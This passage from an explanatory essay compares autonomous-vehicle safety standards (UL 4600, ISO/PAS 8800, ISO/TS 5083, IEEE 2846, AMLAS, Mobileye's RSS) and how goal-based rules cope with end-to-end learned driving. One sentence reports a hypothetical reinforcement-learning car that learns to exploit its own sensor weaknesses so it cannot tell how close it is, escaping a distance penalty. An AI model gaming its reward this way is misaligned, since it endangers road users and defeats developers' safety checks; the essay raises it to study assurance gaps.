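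UL 4600 sets no acceptable level of risk, so the developer also chooses one. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) sets out the underlying definitions, under which a vehicle is "safe" if its remaining risk is "acceptable" as defined in the safety case. The people who write the case therefore have a lot of freedom, but they have to consider the risk of the whole system. UL 4600 highly recommends adding up the individual risks. If a vehicle has 1,000 independent hazards, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone in an hour of driving, the total is about one in a million per hour. That may be too high even though each hazard looks negligible.

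An independent assessor must sign off on the safety case but may work for the company that wrote it. The company doesn't have to show the case to the public or to any outside firm, and it receives no certificate. Koopman said only "the people in the room" would know about a successful assessment. An in-house assessor can understand the vehicle very well but may find it hard to reject a colleague's argument shortly before launch.

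Developers keep working on the safety case after launch. They monitor what UL 4600 calls safety performance indicators, which Edge Case Research (2020) describes as checks on whether the vehicle behaves safely and whether the safety case's assumptions are true. Suppose a developer assumed that unexpected snow would force one stop in 100,000 trips, but the fleet records five such stops in its first 50,000 trips. If the assumption were correct and the stops independent, the chance of five or more would be about 1 in 6,000. The developer now has good reason to revise the argument about snow, even though nobody has been hurt. It should first check whether a single storm caused all five stops.

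UL 4600 is meant to work alongside other standards. A developer can cite conformity with ISO 26262 or ISO 21448 as part of the safety case but doesn't have to use either. Radlak noted that the first edition related its requirements to only some clauses of ISO 26262, those on change management and hardware.

UL 4600 does not cover human supervision, so it offers little help with driver assistance. For example, if a vehicle that should never hand over control suddenly gives an occupant three seconds to take the wheel, the standard covers the mistaken handover but not whether three seconds is long enough.

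### Requirements for learned software

The December 2019 voting draft covers sensing, perception and machine learning in Sections 8.3 to 8.5. The vast majority of its content is identical to the first edition's, according to its archive record (UL, 2019).

Clause 8.4.1, for example, requires the developer to claim that perception performs acceptably and to support the claim with at least two figures, according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021). These are the rates of false negatives (objects the software misses) and false positives (objects it reports that aren't there). A developer therefore can't report only a low miss rate when the software often brakes for objects that aren't there. The developer can add other relevant measures. The clause prescribes no test and leaves the developer to argue that the rates are low enough.

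The third edition's scope also includes the effects of inaccurate, incomplete or biased data, explicitly including training data for machine learning. A developer whose training images show few wheelchair users would have to argue that the resulting risk is acceptable. Edge Case Research also lists training data among the possible root causes to investigate when a safety performance indicator raises an alert about a problem on the road.

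Developers of driverless vehicles could use these requirements more than four years before ISO/PAS 8800 was published. The requirements are broad, though. An assessor could object if a developer said nothing about gaps in its training data, but would have no numerical limit for judging whether an explanation was good enough.

### What changed between editions

| Edition | Published | Time since previous edition | Main changes | Changes closest to learned software |
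|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 April 2020 | None | New standard | Requirements for perception and machine learning |
| Second | 15 March 2022 | 23 months | Safety cases, risk, assessment, sensors, object tracking, exit from the vehicle, terminology | Sensors and object tracking |
| Third | 17 March 2023 | 12 months | Trucks, duties after a crash | None among the announced changes |

The second edition made the larger changes. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022) lists seven in its summary of the edition. Two of them, on sensors and object tracking, fall in the section that also covers perception and machine learning. Object tracking links detections over time, so that the car treats a cyclist in successive images as one moving person. Engineers can train tracking software or write it by hand. None of the seven groups that drafted the changes had machine learning as its named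 subject.

The change to assessment may have mattered more for learned software than either of these. Under the first edition, the independent assessor mainly checked that the safety case was complete and traceable, while people within the development team judged its technical substance. The second edition gives the independent assessor both jobs, according to *ANSI/UL 4600 Version 2 (2022)*, a post published on the day of its release. For example, an assessor who used to check that the safety case included a miss rate now also had to judge whether the tests behind it were adequate. The change applies to hand-written software too, but it probably helps more with learned software, because reviewers can learn so little from its code.

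The third edition mainly widened the range of vehicles covered. The first edition's prompt lists were written for light road vehicles. A separate panel had begun work on a truck standard, UL 4600-2, but its members decided that trucks and cars were too similar to need two documents. UL Standards & Engagement's *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published* announced that the panels had merged. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) explains that the third edition then added truck-specific examples to the existing text.

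The new text on duties after a crash concerns the people who deal with the vehicle. It covers vehicles left in unsafe positions, equipment that could switch on while someone is working nearby, and instructions for safe handling. These additions are useful, but they would apply equally to a vehicle with no trained software. The third edition has 291 pages, only ten more than the first.

Revision was quick, but little of it concerned machine learning. Counting announced changes is a crude measure, because a short amendment to a machine learning clause could matter more than many examples about trucks. Still, *ANSI/UL 4600 Version 2 (2022)* describes the vast majority of that edition's changes as leaving the standard's nature and general requirements intact, and the third edition's announced changes were narrower.

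### The promise of frequent updates

In 2020 Underwriters Laboratories expected to update UL 4600 about once a year. By September 2021 the expectation was "every year or two", according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial page by a principal contributor. The page describes continuous maintenance, in which the publisher can issue changes when needed instead of waiting for a review every five years or so.

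The first two intervals between editions, about 23 and 12 months, fitted the later forecast, but the current one does not. Even a two-year cycle would have produced a fourth edition by March 2025. In June 2026, ANSI's shop still labelled the 2023 edition of UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* "Most recent". In late August, 41 months after its publication, that edition was also the newest in the history kept by GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards. ISO took about as long to get from its first text on SOTIF to the full ISO 21448.

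A revision may be under way with little public sign of it. ANSI's *Standards Action* (2025) explains that publishers need not file a project notice before revising a standard under continuous maintenance. UL Standards & Engagement's *UL 4600 Preliminary Review Proposal Draft* (2024) is dated April 2024, but it carries a note that the first edition is now available, so it is almost certainly the old draft on a new web page rather than a sign of new work.

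Users may have wanted stability, since every change to a prompt can force developers to reopen a finished argument. The panel allowed companies to keep using an older edition for a reasonable transition period. But it already knew that frequent updates would cause this rework when its members were expecting one every year or two, so a wish for stability explains a slower pace better than it explains 41 months without an edition.

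Low demand for changes is a more plausible explanation. UL Standards & Engagement says that companies may use UL 4600 as guidance instead of as a certification programme, and a company using it that way can adapt it without waiting for a new edition. The panel also had fewer of its original industry members. Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora in early 2021, and Argo AI closed in 2022. Engineers have not abandoned the standard. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) still builds on it, though this doesn't show that users are asking for changes.

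The goals may not have needed to change. A requirement to report and defend a miss rate applies to a 2026 detector just as it did to a 2019 one. It is harder to apply to an end-to-end system that never produces a list of detected objects, so at least Clause 8.4.1 could need review as such systems begin to drive without supervision.

The 2023 changes were small, mainly adding trucks and crash procedures. A panel with urgent problems to fix would probably have done more, so the changes are consistent with either low demand or durable goals. Outsiders can't distinguish between these explanations without the panel's records. The publisher has missed its own forecast, but that alone doesn't make the text out of date.

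### Why UL 4600 is hard to compare with ISO's standards

UL 4600 shows that a publisher can take a long standard with requirements for machine learning from first draft to publication in 13 months, including a vote by people from competing companies. Drafting ISO/PAS 8800 took three times as long, but that period starts when the project was registered, while UL's starts with a draft already written. ISO approved its committee draft in March 2024 and published the document less than nine months later, so it was not obviously slower than UL once it had a full text.

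UL gained its advantage earlier, during drafting. Prince and Wagner began talking in late April 2018, and a draft was ready 11 months later. ISO took 30 months to reach an approved committee draft. A few people who largely agree on an approach can write quickly, especially when one of them has a clear idea of what the document should contain. ISO's working groups have to reconcile the views of experts from many countries before the national bodies vote, whereas UL needed agreement from a panel of 31 individuals.

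Relying on one principal author has drawbacks. Koopman co-founded Edge Case Research, which sells tools and services for testing autonomous vehicles and validating their safety, according to The Robot Report. A standard that requires detailed safety cases could bring such a firm more business. The panel's vote provided some protection, and UL 4600 doesn't require anyone to buy outside services. But 31 people who comment on a finished draft are less likely to question its basic approach than a committee that starts from competing proposals.

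UL also avoided some of the most contentious subjects by leaving acceptable risk, ethics and the supervision of human drivers outside the standard. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves most numbers to developers too, so this can explain only part of the difference in speed. One case is not enough to separate the effects of the small panel, the lead author, the narrow scope and the goal-based form, so a committee that copied only the goal-based form could still take three years to agree on a first draft.

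## Whether goal-based requirements outlast technical change

A rule that states what a developer must show, without fixing the method, should still apply when the method changes. This is the main argument for goal-based standards such as UL 4600, and it is older than learned driving software. Penny, Eaton and colleagues (2001), in *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation*, illustrate it with a cliff. A prescriptive rule requires a rail one metre high along the edge, while a goal-based rule requires the owner to keep people from falling off. If someone invents a better barrier, the owner can use it in place of the rail under the goal-based rule, but the prescriptive rule would have to be amended first.

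### Mines, oil platforms and air traffic control

*Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, traces explicit safety cases to the nuclear industry in the 1950s. Two British inquiries later encouraged other regulators to set goals. Lord Robens's committee reported on workplace safety in 1972, and Lord Cullen reported in 1990 on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform where explosions and fire had killed 167 people.

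Penny and her co-authors, who worked for the Civil Aviation Authority and the safety consultancy Adelard, took three criticisms of prescriptive rules from these reports. A company that has followed every rule has met its legal duty, so after an accident people blame whoever wrote the rules. The rules are also based on past experience, which may not suit a new kind of product. And when practice improves, old rules can keep a company from adopting the better method. Adelard sold tools for writing safety cases, so it had an interest in criticising prescriptive rules, but the criticisms don't depend on that interest. In Britain, new defence, nuclear and rail systems now need a safety case before approval.

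The paper's example is SW01, a draft rule for software in ground-based air traffic systems. One of its goals is that all safety evidence must come from a known software version and a known range of the data that adapts the software to a site. The drafters had ordinary programs in mind, but a carmaker that tests a detector with one set of weights and sells it with another would not meet the goal as written.

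A rule lasts as long as the thing it names stays relevant, so some prescriptive rules last as well as goal-based ones. In 1862 a broken beam blocked the only shaft of Hartley Colliery in northern England, and 204 miners suffocated. British law then required at least two ways out of every seam. This rule prescribes a design, but it still makes sense after every change in how miners cut coal because they still need a way out.

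### Three requirements and the move to end-to-end driving

The move from separate modules to end-to-end driving software tests the argument. In modular software, a trained detector lists nearby road users and their positions, and a separate planner, which may be hand-written, uses the list to choose a path. End-to-end software may choose a path without producing such a list.

| Requirement | In a modular car | In an end-to-end car | Does it survive? |
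|---|---|---|---|
| Tests must run every branch of the code | A useful check on a hand-written planner | Easy to meet, but says almost nothing about the driving | Only for the remaining hand-written parts |
| Developers must argue that the car is safe in hazardous scenarios (SOTIF) | Evidence from the detector, the planner and the whole car | Evidence mostly from the whole car | Yes, but it costs more to meet |
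| Developers must justify the training data | Applies to labelled images | Applies to recorded driving | Yes, if its wording is broad enough |

Suppose a hand-written planner contains 400 yes-or-no decisions, and therefore 800 branches. Testers who have run all 800 have at least tried the instruction for giving way to a cyclist on a roundabout. If a neural network replaces the planner, its weights determine that behaviour, and there is no separate instruction to test. The remaining code might have 20 branches, all of which run in the first minute of any drive. Testers would then quickly reach 100% branch coverage, but that figure would no longer show how much of the car's driving behaviour they had tested.

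Salay and colleagues argued in 2017 that an end-to-end system no longer has software units in the usual sense. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) notes that ISO 26262 explicitly requires unit-level evidence, including unit verification. Branch coverage may still have a smaller role. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) predicts that practical systems will need a monitor to constrain what the network proposes, and if engineers write that monitor by hand, they should test all its branches.

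A defender of prescriptive rules could answer that when a new design can't meet a requirement, this may be a useful warning against the design. The Waterloo group advised ISO not to encourage end-to-end learning. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) includes mandatory safety certification among its criteria for choosing a design, and favours modular systems for safety-critical uses with limited resources. But end-to-end software passes branch coverage easily, so that requirement gives no such warning, though a rule requiring separately testable parts would have.

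The SOTIF argument still holds for end-to-end cars because it starts from situations on the road. A pedestrian in front of a low sun is equally at risk from a modular car and an end-to-end one. But the evidence is harder to get for an end-to-end car. When a modular car fails to brake, engineers can look up the detector's score, find that it was 0.3 and add a radar. With an end-to-end car, they may not know whether it missed the pedestrian or predicted that she would wait. They also need a simulator or a test track, because recorded images are no longer enough.

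Updates to an end-to-end system also require more retesting. The team behind the hypothetical city car needed about 60,000 encounters to show that its detector met the daylight limit. If the team later changes only the planner, those results still hold. Retraining an end-to-end system to merge more smoothly could alter how it responds to pedestrians, so the team would have to show again that the car stops for them.

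The requirement to justify training data holds up best as technology changes, and it becomes more important as training determines more of the car's behaviour. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) calls independence from any particular architecture a key advantage of basing safety assurance on data. The evidence a developer must provide still changes with the type of system. The developer of a detector must show that the training images include enough wheelchair users, and the developer of an end-to-end system must also show that the recorded drivers behaved safely around them.

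An end-to-end system may also need far more data than one whose parts are trained separately. With ten kinds of road user, ten kinds of weather and ten manoeuvres, a separate detector has to learn 100 combinations of road user and weather, and a separate planner 100 combinations of road user and manoeuvre. An end-to-end system has to learn 1,000 combinations of all three. This count is pessimistic, because networks can generalise across combinations. Salay and his co-authors nevertheless reported that end-to-end training sets must in some cases be exponentially larger, citing a paper co-written by Shashua.

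A narrowly worded data requirement could still become obsolete. In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, so its mistakes may come from the reward. The Waterloo group imagined a car that loses points for driving too close to others and learns to exploit weaknesses in its sensors so that it can't tell how close it is. Its developers could justify every recording and still miss the problem. Online learning, in which a car keeps learning after sale, would raise another difficulty. The 2025 survey objects to it because the car's safety would depend on how its owner used it.

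Goals can go out of date in the same way. In an example from UL Standards & Engagement, a safety case supports the goal of avoiding pedestrians with the sub-goal that the car manoeuvres around "detected pedestrians" and stops if it can't. An end-to-end car may have no list of detected pedestrians to compare with its path. The overall goal still applies, but the sub-goal assumes a modular design. Goal-based requirements are therefore much more durable when they concern what happens on the road than when they refer to parts inside the car.

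### What assessors and small firms lose

A developer writes a safety case to win approval, which gives it a reason to leave out evidence that weakens its case. Even an honest team may look mainly for evidence that supports its conclusion. Review is supposed to correct this, but *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes manual review as slow and laborious, with assessors sometimes having to search the documents for the argument. They may check the presentation and neglect the reasoning.

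One remedy is to make developers record "defeaters", which are specific reasons to doubt a step in the argument. For the campus shuttle, one defeater would be that all the recordings date from summer. The list gives an assessor a starting point, but it will omit problems the team never thought of, such as umbrellas. The method works only if someone with no stake in the launch also looks for defeaters, but UL 4600 lets a company use its own employee as the assessor.

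Assessors also need a basis for deciding when an argument is good enough. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), from TU Braunschweig, finds that automated driving has no explicit requirements for constructing a safety argument. It proposes a general structure covering the product, the development process, conformity with standards and laws, the context, and the soundness of the argument. A common structure makes omissions easier to spot, but two arguments with the same headings can still be based on very different amounts of testing.

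Unequal rigour was already a concern when SW01 was written, because companies could cite standards from different industries. SW01 therefore limited the acceptable arguments and graded the required evidence from level 1 to level 5. At the higher levels, a developer needs a second, independent argument, for instance one from analysis as well as one from testing. There was also a wish to require more of inexperienced contractors and unusually complex projects, but no acceptable way was found to write that into the rule. The levels would narrow the differences between firms but make the rule more prescriptive.

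Small firms have the strongest complaint about goal-based requirements. By 2001, parts of two British defence standards, 00-55 and 00-56, had been goal-based for several years, and some contractors struggled to produce reasonable arguments or convincing evidence. Some had to hire safety specialists who didn't know the product. Others asked their safety staff to justify a finished design, or discovered too late that nobody had recorded how long the equipment had been running. With a fixed list of tests, they would have known from the start what to record.

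Penny and her colleagues recommended training, worked examples and reusable arguments, but acknowledged that most real safety cases were commercially confidential. This has helped less than they hoped. Habli and his co-authors later found very few reports of firms reusing argument templates, particularly those from other organisations. A large company can cope with an open-ended standard. Nat Beuse, then Uber's head of self-driving safety, told Mobility Engineering that nobody could pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it, but Uber had already published its own safety case framework. For smaller firms, a regulator could keep the goal and publish one accepted way of meeting it. A firm could then use that method without further argument, or make the case for a better one.

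### Whether safety cases make anything safer

This assumes that writing a safety case improves safety, and the evidence for that is poor. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases at York, found little serious research on whether the effort would be better spent on other safety work. The main study they cite, a 2017 review, relied entirely on published literature and interviews about people's own experience. It collected seven claims, for example that safety cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone. Habli and his colleagues considered the claims too broad to test easily, and described accounts of successful large projects as little more than detailed anecdotes.

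The other studies are small. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015), in a report for NASA, present twelve examples of how different industries use such cases. Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues (2011), in *Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, tried argument templates in two real-world case studies and judged them partly by whether they revealed gaps in the evidence. That test is relevant, but the researchers worked at the university that had developed the templates. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) searched two decades of publications, drew six safety arguments from ten papers, and sorted their defeaters into seven categories. It shows that people do find flaws in safety arguments, but not how often they miss them, because it includes only papers that already discussed defeaters.

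None of these studies compares accidents in similar projects with and without safety cases. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) relays the argument that such a comparison is difficult because industries that use safety cases have rare but severe accidents, and because the effect of a safety case is hard to separate from that of the surrounding safety culture.

To illustrate the first problem, suppose 50 oil platforms each have a 1% chance of a major accident per year. Over ten years, the expected number of accidents would be five, or two and a half if safety cases halved the risk. But if safety cases had no effect, there would still be about a one-in-eight chance of two accidents or fewer. A decade of data from all 50 platforms therefore could not settle whether safety cases reduce the risk.

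More detailed guidelines can also have a good record. Rushby, in *Interpretation of Assurance Case Arguments*, reports no aircraft incidents caused by flaws in software implementation under the DO-178 guidelines, whose objectives specify what developers must check. He adds that nobody really knows why the guidelines work, so it is hard to predict whether they would suit new kinds of aircraft. He also notes that moving from version B to version C took ten years. His account supports the view that detailed rules are slow to update, but it doesn't suggest that they are less safe while the technology stays the same.

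Rae and McDermid (2012), in *Goal-Based Safety Standards*, asked whether the preference for goals or prescriptions has an empirical basis or merely reflects different worldviews, and reached no definitive conclusion. Until better studies exist, the argument for goal-based rules in a fast-changing field has to rest mainly on how long the rules stay applicable. The end-to-end test supports goal-based rules on this point, at least when the goals are set at the level of the road.

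### AMLAS and the work left to developers

A standard that leaves out methods goes out of date slowly, but someone still has to invent the methods. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios for Safety Assurance* identifies this lack of methods in ISO/PAS 8800.

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, filled part of the gap in February 2021, ten months after the first edition of UL 4600. AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building a safety case alongside a machine learning component. It has six stages, which for a pedestrian detector would look like this:

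1. Scope. The team describes the detector's role in the car and the hazards to which it could contribute.
2. Safety requirements. It turns the car's safety goals into requirements for the detector, such as a maximum miss rate in rain.
3. Data. It specifies the images it needs, collects them and checks them for gaps.
4. Learning. It trains the detector and records why it chose that design.
5. Verification. It tests the detector against the requirements on separate data.
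6. Deployment. It installs the detector in the car and checks that the earlier results still hold there.

Each stage of AMLAS comes with a template for its part of the safety argument, and the whole process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) uses AMLAS to build a safety case for the machine learning component of a pedestrian emergency braking system. A small firm could use AMLAS as the step-by-step method that UL 4600 lacks, but the firm would still have to decide what miss rate is acceptable.

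According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), AMLAS covers only offline supervised learning, and its safety requirements always concern a model's performance and robustness. It can therefore be applied to an end-to-end system that learns only from recordings of human drivers, but developers of a system trained by reward need an extension or another method.

Cars that take spoken or written instructions need further additions. Yu and colleagues judged that existing approaches were unsuitable for vision-language-action models because those approaches did not address hazards that come from the user's instructions. They wrote new templates and extended the usual hazard analysis to include "safe events", the expected results when the car follows a harmless instruction. Their paper appeared in March 2026, almost six years after UL 4600 was first published.

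The University of York can revise AMLAS without a ballot of national bodies, so the method can change much faster than an ISO standard. But AMLAS is only guidance. If a supplier skips the data stage, an assessor can't reject its detector for that reason alone unless a contract, a regulator or a standard requires the work.

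## Industry white papers that became standards

Guidance such as AMLAS gains authority if a standards committee adopts it. In 2019, eleven companies published a white paper on automated driving that they wanted a standards committee to adopt. ISO published a similar report 17 months later, but did not publish a version with requirements until 2025. A safety model from Mobileye also led to an IEEE standard, which uses the same kind of assumptions as the model but does not require its formula.

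### From eleven companies to ISO

The companies published their paper on 2 July 2019. Infineon's press release, *Automotive and Mobility Industry Leaders Publish First-of-its-Kind Framework for Safe Automated Driving* (2019), calls it a "non-binding" framework. The companies were the carmakers Audi, BMW, Daimler, FCA US and Volkswagen, the suppliers Aptiv, Continental and Infineon, and the technology companies Baidu, HERE and Intel. Audi belongs to Volkswagen, so the group was slightly narrower than a count of eleven companies implies. Neither Waymo nor Tesla took part.

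*Safety First for Automated Driving* (Wood, Robbel and colleagues, 2019) starts from twelve principles for cars at automation levels 3 and 4, covering topics such as the operational design domain, handovers between driver and car, predictable behaviour in traffic, and security. According to Mercedes-Benz, developers can trace the main goal, being safer than the average driver, down to safety objectives for individual components. None of the principles specifically addresses trained software, which the paper leaves to an appendix.

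ITS International reported plans to put the next version of *Safety First for Automated Driving* forward for international standardisation, and an interview published by HERE describes the paper's principles as the start of a process to create the necessary standards. ISO published the Technical Report ISO/TR 4804 on 3 December 2020 and replaced it with the Technical Specification ISO/TS 5083 on 29 April 2025.

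| | White paper (2019) | ISO/TR 4804 (2020) | ISO/TS 5083 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible body | Eleven companies | ISO's road-vehicle committee | Subcommittee SC 32 of the same committee |
| Force | Advice | Advice | Requirements and advice |
| Principles | Twelve | A section and a three-page annex | A section and a four-page annex |
| Architecture | A possible overall structure | A "generic logical architecture" in the main text | No heading of that name; design elements appear as an example |
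| Machine learning | An appendix | A 12-page informative annex | A 17-page informative annex |
| Safety goal | Safer than the average driver | Fewer crashes than human drivers, and no unreasonable risk | Criteria for acceptable risk, which the developer defines |

ISO also replaced a 12-page annex of proposed standards with a four-page list of related ones. It removed "cybersecurity" from the title, though the 2025 text still covers how cybersecurity relates to safety.

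### What gained the force of a requirement

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025) has nine sections headed "Requirements and recommendations". They cover defining the feature, the acceptable risk and the safety requirements; designing and verifying the system; checking what lies outside it; validating the result; and operating the vehicle. A robotaxi company, for instance, now has to deal with the people and services around the car as well as the car's software. The document's example solutions include training for users and instructions for the fire brigade.

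Most of the document is still advice. The clauses with requirements, including some of the examples, take up about 20 of its 158 pages, and the informative annexes take up 113.

The goal of being safer than the average driver did not become a requirement. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and cybersecurity for automated driving systems* (2020) had already broadened it into "positive risk balance", which includes the expectation that automated vehicles will cause fewer crashes on average than drivers do. In a note to the definition, positive risk balance is one concept a developer can consider when setting a criterion under ISO's SOTIF document. In the 2025 specification, a quantitative risk balance is an "example solution", so a company can argue for a different criterion.

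Machine learning's place in the documents changed even less. The 2019 white paper covered it in an appendix, and ISO kept it in an informative annex in both later documents. The annex grew by five pages between 2020 and 2025, but a company can conform to ISO/TS 5083 without following it. The lack of requirements for trained components in these documents matters less than it would have a year earlier, because ISO/PAS 8800, published four months before ISO/TS 5083, contains such requirements.

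ISO also exempted systems that were already in operation or under development when it published the specification, so the authors' companies could keep selling their current systems and finish those they had begun without applying it.

### What the shared contents can prove

The link between the two ISO documents is certain, because the foreword of ISO/TS 5083 names ISO/TR 4804 as the document it replaces. Both scopes also refer to principles "derived from worldwide applicable publications". The link to the white paper is less direct, because neither the foreword nor the introduction of ISO/TR 4804 mentions it. The evidence is the companies' announced plan and the matching contents. The 2020 report covers the same levels of automation as the white paper, and it has a set of principles, a general architecture and an annex on deep neural networks. That is too much overlap for coincidence, especially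 since the report appeared 17 months after the companies announced their plan.

Even so, the shared content does not show that the white paper changed what ISO would have written. Both texts draw on older documents. The 2020 report takes its definitions of safety from ISO 26262, of the driving task from SAE J3016, and of SOTIF from ISO's 2019 document. Two groups of engineers working separately from those three sources would have used many of the same words. The same firms also send experts to ISO's committees, who could have contributed their ideas there without first publishing a paper.

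A paper can also influence a standard in ways the wording does not show. A committee might read the paper, reject its approach and write something better as a result. Distinguishing these possibilities would require the comments that national bodies made on the drafts and the committee's replies, which ISO does not normally publish.

There is better evidence of influence on ISO/PAS 8800, since ISO's proposal for that document included a plan to use ideas from ISO/TR 4804. The proposal does not show which of those ideas the committee kept.

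### Whether the white paper saved time

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| White paper, July 2019 | ISO/TR 4804, December 2020 | 17 months |
| ISO/TR 4804, December 2020 | ISO/TS 5083, April 2025 | 53 months |
| White paper, July 2019 | ISO/TS 5083, April 2025 | 70 months |

ISO probably published its first document on the subject earlier because of the paper. Seventeen months is short for ISO and close to the 13 months UL 4600 took. In both cases, a small group had written a long text before a larger body took over.

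But UL's draft, unlike the white paper, already contained requirements. ISO's project for a version with requirements started on 11 December 2020, eight days after the Technical Report came out, and took more than 52 months. ISO/PAS 8800 took 39 months without a comparable predecessor. The start of ISO's project could also be dated later, since ISO did not mark the Technical Report for revision until May 2022. Counted from then, the work took just under three years, still only about three months less than ISO/PAS 8800.

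About 47 of the 52 months had passed before the final ballot began. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2024), the ballot opened on 21 November 2024 and closed eight weeks later, and publication followed in April. Turning advice into requirements probably took much of the time before the ballot. A company can accept a recommendation it dislikes and then ignore it, but it has good reason to oppose the same sentence as a requirement.

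The white paper mostly served as interim guidance while engineers waited for ISO requirements, but it was still useful. In December 2020, two months after Waymo opened its driverless service to the public, engineers could consult 12 pages from ISO on deep neural networks, even though ISO had not yet registered a project on AI. Developers who wanted requirements for a driverless car already had UL 4600.

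### Mobileye's formula for a safe gap

Mobileye's plan to rule out collisions with a hand-written model became public in August 2017 under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The model defines safe distances and the proper response when a car gets too close. Its best-known rule gives the minimum gap to the car in front:

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*B*)

Here *v* is the speed of the following car and *u* is the speed of the car in front. The following car takes *ρ* seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to *a*. It then brakes at *b* or harder, while the car in front brakes at no more than *B*. The first two terms give the distance the following car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the stopping distance of the car in front. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

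Suppose both cars travel at 72 km/h, or 20 metres a second. The following car responds in half a second and may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared until then. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and the car in front at up to 8. The minimum gap is

10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25 ≈ 29 metres

or about one and a half seconds of driving. If these assumptions hold, the following car will not hit the one in front. The result depends heavily on them, as the same calculation with one assumption changed at a time shows:

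| Changed assumption | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| None | 29 m |
| The car in front never brakes harder than 6 m/s² | 21 m |
| The following car is on snow and can brake at only 3 m/s² | 59 m |
| The car in front hits a wall and stops at once | 54 m |

A developer could use the second row to let its cars follow more closely and still say they obey the formula. Nobody would drive with a 54-metre gap in dense traffic, so every developer has to leave some dangerous events out. The safety of the gap therefore depends on who decides which events are reasonable to expect.

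### What IEEE kept

IEEE 2846 deals with that decision. IEEE published the standard on 22 April 2022 (IEEE, 2022), 56 months after Mobileye's model became public. It sets a minimum list of assumptions about other road users that developers must consider in their safety models. In IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), the working group asks whether a car should allow for people jumping sideways into the road at any moment, or only for what experience makes reasonably foreseeable. The group chose to include only what is reasonably foreseeable.

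The group let developers use Mobileye's RSS formula or another model. The overview describes a "technology-neutral" standard that lists attributes common to several contributed models and gives methods for checking whether a model accounts for the required assumptions. In the example above, the model would have to account for how hard the car in front might brake, but the standard apparently leaves open whether the figure is 6 or 8. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior*, a later project, covers ways of choosing such values.

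This approach is better suited to software with an explicit safety model. An end-to-end network has no line of code specifying how hard other cars can brake, so its developer would need to add a separate monitor to have any assumptions to check.

Intel's RSS model probably had some influence on the 2019 white paper, since Intel participated in it, but calling the paper an extension of the model, as MobileSyrup (2019) does, overstates the connection. Most of the paper's twelve principles, such as those on security and handovers, have little to do with keeping a safe distance, and neither ISO document has a heading on RSS. Robotics and Automation News' *Auto industry leaders publish new automated driving safety framework* also says that the paper builds on RSS. Intel owned Mobileye and had an interest in presenting the paper this way.

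The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium offers a weaker case of descent. Ford, General Motors and Toyota founded it with SAE in 2019 to publish best practices that could inform formal standards, for example on how to describe an operational design domain. SAE also writes standards on such subjects, but a shared subject and a shared parent organisation do not establish that a best practice became an SAE standard. (The "AVSC" in IEEE's record of standard 2846 is an IEEE committee, not this consortium.)

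### Whether the authors set the terms for judging themselves

Early papers give competitors and regulators a common vocabulary. ISO/TR 4804 has more than 60 definitions, many adapted from older standards, so that a carmaker and its supplier can mean the same thing by "minimal risk manoeuvre". Without agreed terms, two firms might compare test results without noticing that they had measured different things.

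The drawback is that companies can choose terms that suit their products. An automated fleet can be "safer than the average driver" overall and still put some people at greater risk. Suppose that over a given distance human drivers cause 100 serious crashes, of which 25 injure pedestrians. A fleet that causes 80, of which 40 injure pedestrians, has a positive risk balance by that measure, although it injures pedestrians in 60% more crashes. Only companies with a stake in automated driving wrote the white paper, whereas the panel that approved UL 4600 included the Center for Auto Safety.

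The later documents only partly support this worry. ISO did not impose the average-driver goal, and people from outside the eleven companies helped draft the standard. The engineering firm HORIBA MIRA led the British delegation, according to its *ISO/TS 5083 Has Landed*. The firm works for the car industry, so it is hardly neutral, but it had no white paper to defend. But ISO left the choice of risk criterion to the developer, so a company can still adopt the average-driver goal and justify it in its own safety case.

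The IEEE standard had a more obvious conflict of interest. Jack Weast of Intel chaired the working group for more than two years, while Intel owned Mobileye, whose RSS model the group was considering. If the group had required RSS, Mobileye's rivals would have had to adopt or imitate it. Fierce Electronics' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars* describes a group of about 30 members with one vote per organisation, which gave rivals a way to block such a requirement. When Weast stepped down, IEEE (2022) named Francesca Favaro of Waymo as acting chair.

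The votes did not remove every advantage Mobileye had. It already had a model built on explicit assumptions when the group made such assumptions the subject of the standard, so it may have had less work to do than a firm that relied on a trained policy. The match could equally mean that Mobileye had a good idea early. The group's discussions might show whether members proposed a different approach and why they dropped it, but the published scope records only the outcome.

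## Laws on automated driving written before the standards were ready

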